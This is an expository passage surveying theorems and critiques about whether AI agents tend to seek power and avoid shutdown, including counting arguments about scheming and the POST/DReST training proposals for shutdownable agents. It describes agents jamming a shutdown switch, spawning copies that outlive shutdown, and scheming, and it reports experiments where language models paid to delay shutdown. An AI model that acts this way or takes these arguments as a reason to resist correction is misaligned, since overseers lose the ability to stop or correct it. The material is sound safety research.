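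Most cases lie in between, and a small change to the proof covers them. Suppose B contains n copies of S, and a swap never divides a utility function's probability by more than k. Each function that favours S then has n partners that favour B, each at least 1/k as probable as the original, and no two functions share a partner. The odds in favour of B are therefore at least n/k to 1. For the lamp, this guarantees better than even odds only if k is below 4. If k is 40, the odds could be ten to one in favour of shutdown.

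A critic of the theorems gave an example in which a lopsided count of goals hardly matters. An agent can end a game at any of a million steps, and each of its possible goals rewards ending it at exactly one of them. Only one goal in a million rewards ending the game immediately. But someone who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can train it to do so, and the number of other possible goals does little to make this harder.

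### Treating every outcome alike

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. Tarsney uses symmetric distributions, which incorporate this principle, and Gallow's independent draws are close to it.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we inscribe an equilateral triangle in a circle and pick a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until we know what process produces the chord. The lamp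 example had the same problem, since its three descriptions of an outcome gave 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2.

A commenter replied that some definite process produces an AI system's goals, even if we don't know the details, and that almost any process we might write down would rarely produce goals that are good for people unless we put a lot of specific information into it. The post's author answered by analogy that only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts counting as weak evidence, which gets weaker the further the count is from how developers train real systems. This position is sensible, but it means that we shouldn't give the figure of four-fifths special weight once we know anything about who built the controller.

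### Preferring simple goals

People usually give machines goals they can describe briefly, so an observer might consider simpler utility functions more likely. One standard rule halves a function's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it.

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, at first thought that a version of the theorem would survive this change, because a swapped function can be described as the original plus an instruction to swap two outcomes. But in Turner's pixel example, the instruction must specify one of 10¹⁹⁶ histories, which takes about 651 bits. Each swapped function is then about 2⁶⁵¹ times less likely than the original. There are about 10¹⁹⁶, or 2⁶⁵¹, swapped functions, so together they are only about as likely as the original. Describing the environment and the swap takes more bits. If it takes another 100, the guaranteed odds fall to 1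 to 2¹⁰⁰, too low to be useful. Shah withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed this out. He still expected similar results in practice, because the true odds may be far better than the guaranteed ones.

The table pairs four simple goals in the lamp example with their opposites and gives the better first press for each when the wire is sound.

| Goal | Better first press | Opposite goal | Better first press |
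|---|---|---|---|
| As many lit steps as possible | 2 | As many dark steps as possible | 1 (shutdown) |
| Lamp ends lit | 2 | Lamp ends dark | Either |
| Lamp is lit at least once | 2 | Lamp is never lit | 1 (shutdown) |
| As many changes in the reading as possible | 2 | As few changes as possible | Either |

If these eight goals are equally likely and the controller tosses a coin to break ties, it presses 2 with probability 5/8. This is lower than 4/5 because 000 is an unusually simple history, so several short descriptions pick it out. The probability would change with a different list of simple goals. Even with a preference for simplicity, we therefore still have to say which goals are likely.

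### Goals built from a few features

Turner made a related criticism of his own theorem. Real objectives usually depend on a few observable features. Pac-Man, for example, scores points for eating dots, and a football program scores points for touchdowns. If we shuffled either game's rewards among all its possible states, most of the resulting reward functions would look like noise, and no engineer would write them.

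Turner's example is a small gridworld, a map of squares that an agent moves between. The agent maximises its average reward, so only where it ends up matters. Going left leads to two possible final squares, both marked with a triangle, while going right leads to three, marked with circles and stars. If every square has its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the variants favour going right, as in the earlier choice between two histories and three.

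Suppose the reward depends only on the shape. The two triangles then count as one outcome, and going right offers two outcomes, a circle or a star. We can swap the triangle's reward with either of the others, so at least two-thirds of the variants favour going right or are indifferent. Features can also weaken the tendency. If the only feature is whether the agent is alive, there are two rewards to swap, and the guaranteed ratio is 1 to 1 no matter how many states a living agent can reach.

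In another version, the features are the agent's coordinates, and the reward is ax + by. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Swapping a and b can't turn the left-hand squares into the right-hand ones, so the theorem doesn't apply. If a and b are both negative, the agent goes left, and it still goes left when they are swapped.

The lamp example works similarly if the controller's utility is a times the number of lit readings plus b times the number of changes in the reading. Shutdown scores 0. Pressing 2 can score 3a, by keeping the lamp lit, or 2a + 2b, by producing 101. The controller therefore shuts down only if both a and a + b are negative. If the weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of shutdown is 3/8. The controller never shuts down if both weights are certain to be positive, and always does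 if both are certain to be negative.

Turner made the same point about training a program to play StarCraft, a strategy game, with a reward for the resources it holds at the end. With any positive weight, he expects the program to learn to gather that resource and stay in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and then has no reason to care whether it loses. Which of these happens depends on the weights a developer might plausibly choose. (Turner and Tadepalli treat training procedures of this kind as retargetable, which the next section explains.)

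Someone who knows how a system's designers specify objectives can check whether the relevant swaps always lead to other plausible goals, as the theorem requires. This is an advantage over an appeal to indifference. But the check concerns the objectives that designers write down, and a trained system may end up with a different objective.

### Goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for later work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) took that step in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by asking which goals are compatible with what an agent did in training. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action was optimal in each state it visited.

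They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit this training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume it has learned a goal drawn at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely, and that it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Since the agent received no rewards in the new states, they argue that we can reassign those states' rewards and still have a compatible goal.

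This step needs an unlisted condition. It is sound if nothing the agent could do in training leads to the new states, as when someone moves the agent to a new level of a game. If the agent could have reached the new states during training but never tried, a swap might make one of them so rewarding that the agent should have gone there. The swapped goal would then no longer fit the agent's behavior.

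The rest of the proof resembles the one for orbits. In their model, the agent visits the shutdown state only once. Let r be the reward for that visit, and let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to another state that it can keep returning to. If shutdown is strictly best, r is larger than V times the other state's reward. Rewards can't be negative, so if V is above 1, r is also larger than the other reward. After we swap the two rewards, the agent can get V × r by staying on, which is more than the new reward for shutdown. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit make avoiding shutdown at least as good as shutting down.

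Suppose someone trains the lamp controller elsewhere and then connects it to a lamp that runs forever. After pressing 2, the controller can stay in the lit state, for which V is 1/(1 − γ), or move to the dark state one step later and stay there, for which V is γ/(1 − γ). The first value is above 1 for any positive discount factor γ, but the second is above 1 only if γ is above 1/2. The guarantee is therefore one-half if γ is at most 1/2 and two-thirds if γ is larger.

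The assumption about negative rewards also matters. If the controller loses one point each time it visits any state, it loses a point only once by shutting down but at every step by staying on, so it shuts down.

Turner objected mainly to the random draw. He had studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Almost all the goals that fit this training have nothing to do with cheese or the top-right corner in new mazes. One of them rewards only the bottom-left square. A uniform draw therefore gives almost no probability to what the network did in new mazes, where it headed for the top right and then looked for cheese. Turner had predicted roughly this behavior by asking which features had coincided with reward in training.

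Krakovna agreed that the compatible set doesn't tell us in general how a network will behave in new situations, but argued that we can still predict power-seeking, because motives like the ones Turner described would also tend to favour staying active. Turner accepted that the prediction follows from the assumptions but still doubted them. His maze results are good evidence against the uniform draw, which the fraction n/(n + 1) depends on. Krakovna's reply is plausible, but without the uniform draw it is an informal argument about likely motives that no theorem supports.

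Turner also doubted that a trained network contains a reward function that it tries to maximise. Another participant replied that it needn't contain one, since the result requires only that the network act as if it were maximising some reward function. This reply works if the network acts consistently enough, which needs to be tested for each system.

### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the argument about catastrophic risk. His first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the argument needs the premise that many intelligent agents would pursue some aim far enough to disempower humanity permanently, while the theorem is about agents avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take control, but not why the system would try.

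Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad argues that the formal definition of power doesn't support this conjecture. Under that definition, an agent has more power when it is in a better position to achieve its goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales can seek power.

The best reply is that people may need to switch off a system because they have found a fault in its goals. If it resists, they lose a way to correct it, even if it has no goal of controlling anyone. This reply doesn't depend on how developers train the system, but we would still need a separate argument to show that a system that resists correction would disempower humanity.

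Thorstad's second objection is that the threat may be easy to fix. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Nothing there affects the outside world, and its states might represent harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour entering it. In the lamp example, suppose shutdown led to a harmless internal game with 16 distinguishable histories. With independent draws, the probability of pressing 2 would fall from 4/5 to 4/20, or 1/5.

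Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two ways to respond. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have a simple way to make agents harmless. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and so would value them similarly. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

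Turner's work on features suggests a reply to the charge that the second response gives up counting. If the agent cares only about features of the outside world, all of Dreamland has the same features and counts as one outcome, just as the two triangles did. We can then count combinations of features instead of states. However, this reply assumes that training gives the agent goals about the outside world and not about its own internal states.

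A developer's interests provide some support for that assumption. An agent that goes to Dreamland at the first opportunity does no useful work, so the developer would probably change its training or discard it. The agents that developers keep would tend to prefer acting outside Dreamland. This argument also assumes that Dreamland was available while developers were still selecting the agent. If they add it only afterwards, the selection provides no evidence about how the agent will treat it.

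Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. His example is an agent that can shut down, go to a room on the left or go to a room on the right. It assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to anything else. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in one of the rooms would produce an agent that prefers that room, but the original agent still prefers shutdown.

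Thorstad doubts that an agent that is good at learning values could easily have had one of the other value functions, as defenders might argue. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A different upbringing might have given him other values, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have had these two values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

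Thorstad argues that new ways to do harm can increase n in the odds n/k while k increases at least as fast. This is a strong objection to treating all permutations as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers it by swapping rewards only between states that the agent never met in training. Someone who has helped many people across streets has had plenty of training in that situation, so a swap that reversed the values of helping and harming would conflict with their past behavior. The remaining swaps involve unfamiliar situations, where the training data alone don't determine what the agent values.

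Thorstad could respond that intelligent agents value unfamiliar situations by extending what they have already learned, not at random. He notes that GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and that it gave the right moral reasons. This shows that such a system can recognise a bad way of pursuing a goal, though a conversation is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent with real opportunities. The disagreement is about how learned values carry over to new situations, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

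In the earlier version of the paper, Thorstad objected that a model which assumes almost nothing about the designers who choose the rewards can show, at most, that they should use some judgment. Whether their judgment will be good enough depends on the designers and their methods, which the theorem does not model.

### Do counting arguments prove too much?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a similar inference about scheming. A schemer is a system that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for its own aims. Many different goals could lead a system to scheme and so to perform well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to perform well. Some researchers conclude from this that training will probably produce schemers.

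Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument about neural networks trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions, and researchers trained networks on only 992 of them. A function that fits the training data can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 questions, so almost all such functions get almost all of them wrong. But the trained networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

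In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. Training therefore doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the data. This is also evidence against assuming that an agent's goal is drawn uniformly from all the goals compatible with its training.

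Belrose and Pope argue that a goal is usually just a convenient summary of how a system behaves. This is their reply to someone who accepts the point about behavior but still applies indifference to goals, on the grounds that goals cause behavior. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched more plans, it would probably find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent surgery. An explicit score inside a system therefore needn't be a goal that the whole system pursues resourcefully. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

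Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that we should count the ways of implementing a function, not functions. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long. A general rule for addition takes up 100 bits and the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs implement the rule. A table of memorised answers takes up 600 bits and leaves 400 for arbitrary answers to new questions, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ programs. Far more programs therefore implement the rule than use the table. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise, so the addition example doesn't refute it.

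Steven Byrnes concluded that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are equivalent. A program that takes its goal from whatever bits are in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, so there are more versions of it. A system that is able to scheme will give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so its performance won't reveal which goal it has. Byrnes concedes that deception requires planning and extra computation, which makes it less likely by the same kind of count. The argument applies to systems that already have these abilities.

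Hubinger's correction fixes the method, but nobody has used it to calculate how likely a real neural network is to have a dangerous goal. Hubinger agrees that we don't understand the space of network parameters well enough to do this. The orbit theorem needs the same correction, because it counts each utility function once, no matter how many networks would behave as if they had it. Hubinger still thinks instrumental convergence is meaningful evidence of danger, provided we count algorithms.

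A later reviewer of the dispute pointed out that CoinRun agents learned to go for the coin when researchers placed it randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels. This small amount of variety was enough to select the intended goal from an enormous number of alternatives. The result is encouraging where developers know which feature to vary, but less reassuring about a real opportunity to escape shutdown, because developers may not be able to stage one convincingly or safely.

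### Turner's reassessment

Turner's 2021 post about agents that score observation histories now opens with a warning against treating reward functions as goals, a mistake that can seriously damage a reader's understanding of how AI works. In many training methods, reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. If the lamp controller presses 2 and receives a large reward, training makes that press more likely in similar situations. It doesn't follow that the controller now wants reward or has the reward function as its goal.

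The notice doesn't affect the proof, but it undermines one way of applying it. Even if engineers could have chosen any of the permuted reward functions, we can't infer that the trained agent could have had each of the corresponding goals.

Turner judged his 2022 paper with Tadepalli more favourably than the original. He thought it made the same mistake to a lesser degree and might apply to realistic agents and training processes. He still hesitated to publicise it because he believed the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided.

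By March 2024 his criticism was harsher. He wrote that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had led him to waste thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems, and he jokingly called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had published two papers that made them. He thought such arguments were almost no evidence that ordinarily trained language models will scheme without being given any large task.

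He said he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy. He was still worried about people who turn models into autonomous agents and instruct them to complete large projects. An observer may know roughly what goal such an agent has, and can then ask whether shutdown would interfere with that goal, without first assigning probabilities to every possible utility function.

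## Replacing exact maximisation with weaker decision rules

The orbit proof assumed that the agent always picks a lottery with the highest expected utility, which no trained system is likely to do exactly. Turner and Tadepalli found that the result does not require this assumption. It is enough that permuting the agent's goal can move its choice from the smaller option set to the larger one. They call a decision rule with this property retargetable.

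Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a rule picks something from the option set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter may be a utility function, a reward function that developers use in training, or any other setting that we can permute. A parameter favours S if it makes the rule more likely to pick from S than from B, and favours B if it does the reverse. A rule is simply retargetable from S to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours S into one that favours B.

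For n-fold retargetability, there must be n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every parameter that favours S into one that favours B.
2. The new parameters are all admissible.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even from different starting points.

If a rule is n-fold retargetable from S to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters make the rule favour B as make it favour S. The proof of this theorem is the counting step from the orbit theorem.

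### Pac-Man with utilities 10, 5 and 0

Turner and Tadepalli compare several rules in the version of Pac-Man with three outcomes (death, a cherry or an apple). The table shows the probability of survival under four rules for every way of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility. The Boltzmann rule picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is (here T = 1). The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold, here 3.

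| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximiser dies in the first two rows. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns these two rows into the other four, so the ratio of rows where it survives to rows where it dies is 4 to 2. The minimiser dies only when death has utility 0, which gives the same ratio.

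Turner and Tadepalli say that two-thirds of the assignments favour survival under each rule, but this is wrong for the satisficer. Two assignments favour survival, none favours death, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds, because it compares the assignments that favour survival with those that favour death and ignores ties.

The probabilities in each of the last four columns average exactly 2/3. Over all six assignments, these rules treat the three outcomes alike, so each rule gives death a third of the total probability. Making a rule noisier changes which goals lead to death and how reliably they do so, but not how often death occurs on average.

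### Weaker rules for the lamp

When the wire is intact, the lamp controller chooses among five histories. The invented utility function assigns 5 to history 000, 3 to 100, 10 to 101, 1 to 110 and 6 to 111. The table shows how likely the controller is to press 2 under each rule with these utilities, and what each rule favours across all 40,320 permuted variants.

| Rule | Probability of pressing 2 | Variants that favour action 2 | Variants that favour shutdown | Ties |
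|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 1 | 32,256 | 8,064 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 32,256 | 8,064 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 10 | 0.81 | 40,320 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfice, threshold 5 | 0.67 | 28,800 | 2,160 | 9,360 |
| Quantilise, top two-fifths | 1 | 24,192 | 0 | 16,128 |
| Choose a history at random | 0.8 | 40,320 | 0 | 0 |
| Always press 1 | 0 | 0 | 40,320 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the Boltzmann controller almost always picks the best history, so the count is the same as for the maximiser. At temperature 10, even the best history gets less than half of the probability. Shutdown leads to only one history, so no variant makes shutdown more likely than not.

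The satisficer favours shutdown only if 000 reaches the threshold and none of the other four histories does. If exactly one other history does, the two actions tie. (In 720 of the ties, no reachable history is good enough, and the rule doesn't determine a choice.)

A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction of its options. When it picks from the top two of five histories, at least one of them follows action 2, so shutdown is never more likely than action 2. With a fraction of one-fifth, the quantiliser is a maximiser, and with a fraction of one, it picks at random from all five histories.

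Turner and Tadepalli prove that if B contains n copies of S and each swap leaves the full set of lotteries unchanged, the result holds for every rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. This covers every rule in the table except the last. The result fails for a controller that always presses 1, because its choice doesn't depend on its utility function and so no permutation of that function can change it. A controller that always presses 2 is consistent with the result, although its choice doesn't depend on its utility function either.

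As in Pac-Man, every rule except the last shuts down one-fifth of the time on average, excluding cases where the satisficer has no acceptable history. The zeros in the shutdown column therefore do not mean that the noisier controllers are more likely to survive. A weaker rule also makes predictions less certain when we know the goal. A maximiser that scores dark steps always shuts down, but a satisficer that accepts two dark steps also accepts the history 100, so it shuts down only half the time.

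These results assume that the controller chooses among distinct lotteries. It might instead choose among its 128 policies, half of which shut down, while the rest are divided equally among the other four histories. A Boltzmann controller with a very high temperature then favours shutdown whenever 000 has a higher utility than the average of the other four histories. This is true of about 44% of the variants, so the ratio of four to one almost disappears. Unlike exact maximisation, weaker rules depend on how many policies lead to each lottery.

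### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player can jump or move up, down, left or right.

If an agent takes whichever first action has the highest immediate reward, its choice is 4-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions. The same is true of a simple learning agent that tries actions for a while and then takes the one that seemed best, even though it may never have tried the best action.

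This tendency can conflict with survival. If every first action except "down" were fatal, most ways of rewarding single actions would favour a fatal one, while most ways of rewarding final situations would favour going down. The result depends on whether the parameter scores actions or final situations, just as it depended on the choice of outcomes for the lamp.

Turner and Tadepalli next consider an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000. Many more screens are possible outside the first room, with different scores, items and surroundings. If at least n times as many screens are possible outside the room as inside it, the agent's decision rule is n-fold retargetable towards leaving. An agent that picks a reachable final screen at random also tends to leave. This is different from pressing buttons at random, because the agent still chooses its actions to reach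 the screen it picked.

An appendix contains proofs of these results, but the argument about reinforcement learning is informal. The parameter is a set of four weights, one for each kind of item, and the decision rule is the entire training procedure, which turns the weights into a policy. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no weights can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if an algorithm can explore three more rooms, swapping the weights of the key and the sword would make an agent that had stayed in the first room leave it.

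An optimal agent doesn't need this swap, because the paper's list of possible inventories includes one with both a key and a sword. The agent can leave with both, which is worth more than a key alone whenever the weights are positive. The swap matters only if training sometimes fails to find this combination, and we would then need to know how it fails.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method can teach many different tasks. They expect that sufficiently capable methods will produce agents that seek power under most reward settings. In 2022 they thought this wasn't yet dangerous, because agents then couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to resist their designers.

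This argument has an advantage over the theorem about optimal policies because it assumes only that changing the reward changes what the trained agent does, not that the agent wants reward. But someone who applies it still has to show that training responds to the relevant swaps and that the swapped rewards are admissible, which Turner and Tadepalli do not show for any real system.

### Giving up an axiom instead

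Another way to weaken the model is to drop one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but still let the agent optimise. With a sound wire, risk-weighted and lexical agents choose as before, because they need only a ranking of the histories. If there are no ties, permuting the ranking puts each of the five reachable histories first equally often, so four-fifths of the permuted rankings favour action 2.

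When outcomes depend on chance, the orbit proof still works for risk-weighted agents that keep to their plans, as long as B contains copies of S. The proof requires only that relabelling a lottery and the utilities together doesn't change the lottery's value, and that adding lotteries to a set doesn't make its best lottery worse. Both are true of risk-weighted expected utility.

Without copies, caution can change which action most variants favour. In the lamp with the random last reading, 3/5 of the arrangements of the utilities 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 1 favoured action 2. With the risk function r(p) = p³, an even gamble between 0.1 and 1 is worth 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.9 ≈ 0.21, so a certain 0.3 is better, and 8/15 of the arrangements favour shutdown.

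Dropping completeness can change the result even when every outcome is certain. Suppose the controller has ordinary preferences among the four histories that follow action 2, but doesn't rank any of them against 000. Permuting the utilities of the four histories changes which one it aims for after pressing 2, but never gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. The orbit proof doesn't apply, because it would exchange the utilities of 000 and, say, 101, and here 000 has no utility on the same scale.

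### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences of this kind. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down, and its length is the time that takes. Under POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Here an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them.

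If the lamp controller satisfied POST, it might therefore press 2 half the time, which doesn't seem like accepting shutdown. The proposal also relies on a claim about lotteries. Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions imply Neutrality, which means roughly that the agent never gives anything up to change how likely it is to be shut down at one time instead of another.

Suppose the controller's utility is the number of steps in which the lamp is lit. With probability 0.7, an engineer will disconnect the controller's buttons after the first step, which leaves the lamp dark from then on. The controller can light the lamp in the first step or spend that step jamming the engineer's switch. Jamming the switch keeps the lamp dark for that step but lowers the probability of disconnection to 0.1.

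| First step | Lit steps if the engineer disconnects the buttons | Lit steps otherwise | Expected lit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light the lamp | 1 | 3 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 |
| Jam the switch | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser jams the switch. A neutral controller compares the two plans separately for each run length. Lighting the lamp is better whether the run is short or long, so the controller leaves the switch alone.

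Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, explain why an agent that satisfies POST should behave this way. Someone who would settle a choice by tossing a coin, but then pays to bias the coin, wastes money because they could have picked the option they wanted for free. The formal argument assumes that an agent with no preference between two lotteries won't pay to shift probability from one to the other.

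To conclude that the agent won't resist shutdown, they also assume that for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that has the same possible lengths, is at least as good at every length and is better at one of them. They describe the argument as plausible but somewhat speculative.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues tested whether training can produce POST in small gridworlds. In their main example, an agent has four steps to collect coins worth 1, 2 or 3, and pressing a button gives it four more steps. Ordinary training teaches it to press the button and take the coin worth 3.

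Their alternative, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), lowers the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row and can't tell the runs apart. On run i, a coin worth c gives a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is how many earlier runs had the length it has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose three of the first four runs were long and one was short. On the fifth run, the multiplier is 0.9 for a long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent doesn't know which run it is on, it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible for that length.

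They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it chooses between two lengths with equal probability and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They trained ten agents with each reward for 131,072 runs.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the experiment to neural networks. They trained the networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in gridworlds not used in training.

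| Agents | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural networks (PPO) | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Neural networks (A2C) | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The neural networks trained with DReST were less useful than the ordinary networks in the training gridworlds but more useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST networks from overfitting to the training gridworlds.

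*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also trained four language models on 2,048 written choices about when to shut down and how well to do a task. The models then faced choices like the one about jamming the switch. In one, giving up 2 points made a later shutdown more likely. The score fell from 3 to 1 if shutdown came early and from 9 to 7 if it came late, but the expected score rose from 5.1 to 5.5. The table gives the percentage of answers that gave up points to delay shutdown, as reported in the paper's October 2026 update.

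| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST moved all four models towards Neutrality, which is evidence that the training carries over from guaranteed outcomes to lotteries. But on the main test, each model still paid to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of its answers or more, so they remain far from an agent that never pays.

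The first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a larger effect in two smaller models. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused these results. They repeated the experiment with larger models, randomised the order of the options and had the models do some reasoning before each answer.

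### What neutrality costs and what it leaves open

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent should often prefer a longer run, because it can do more good with the extra time. If pressing a button gives the agent time to reach a much larger prize, an agent trained with DReST still presses it only about half the time, and the resulting loss grows without limit as the prize grows. In the main gridworld of Thornley and colleagues, an ideal DReST agent collects 2 in half its runs and 3 in the other half, an average of 2.5, while an agent that always presses the button collects 3. Their measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

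Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral controller ignores that jamming the switch makes a long run more likely.

Cullen and colleagues accept that expected score is closer to what people mean by usefulness. They don't train for it because an agent that maximised it would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in practice, but the experiments have not yet tested this.

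Thorstad also questions whether the sacrifice is necessary. An earlier theorem of Thornley's implies that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it stayed on. But an agent's preferences can change when someone asks it to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also not want to ignore the request.

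Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals and may not care about people's wishes. Thorstad replies that the claim that agents will be this indifferent needs its own defence. That is a fair objection to an argument that catastrophe is likely, but a developer who is unsure whether an agent will care could still want the failsafe, if the agent's task doesn't depend much on running longer.

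The failsafe has gaps even if training works. Neutrality rules out accepting worse performance to avoid shutdown, but it allows the agent to avoid shutdown when doing so leaves its performance unchanged or improves it. In control tests, the language models trained with DReST changed the time of shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so did not lower the score at either length and raised it for at least one.

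An agent could also create other agents that continue its work after it is shut down. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone doesn't prevent this. He expected exact copies to be neutral too, and thought a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

Finally, POST may be as hard to instil reliably as good goals. Thornley thinks it should be easier, because the condition is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.

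## Testing whether an AI system fits the model

The lamp controller's definition includes a utility function, but a language model's doesn't, so a tester has to infer one from the model's choices. Coherent answers aren't enough to apply a power-seeking theorem. The preferences they express might have little influence on what the model does as an agent, or might be about the model's own behavior rather than what happens in the world.

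### From choices to utilities

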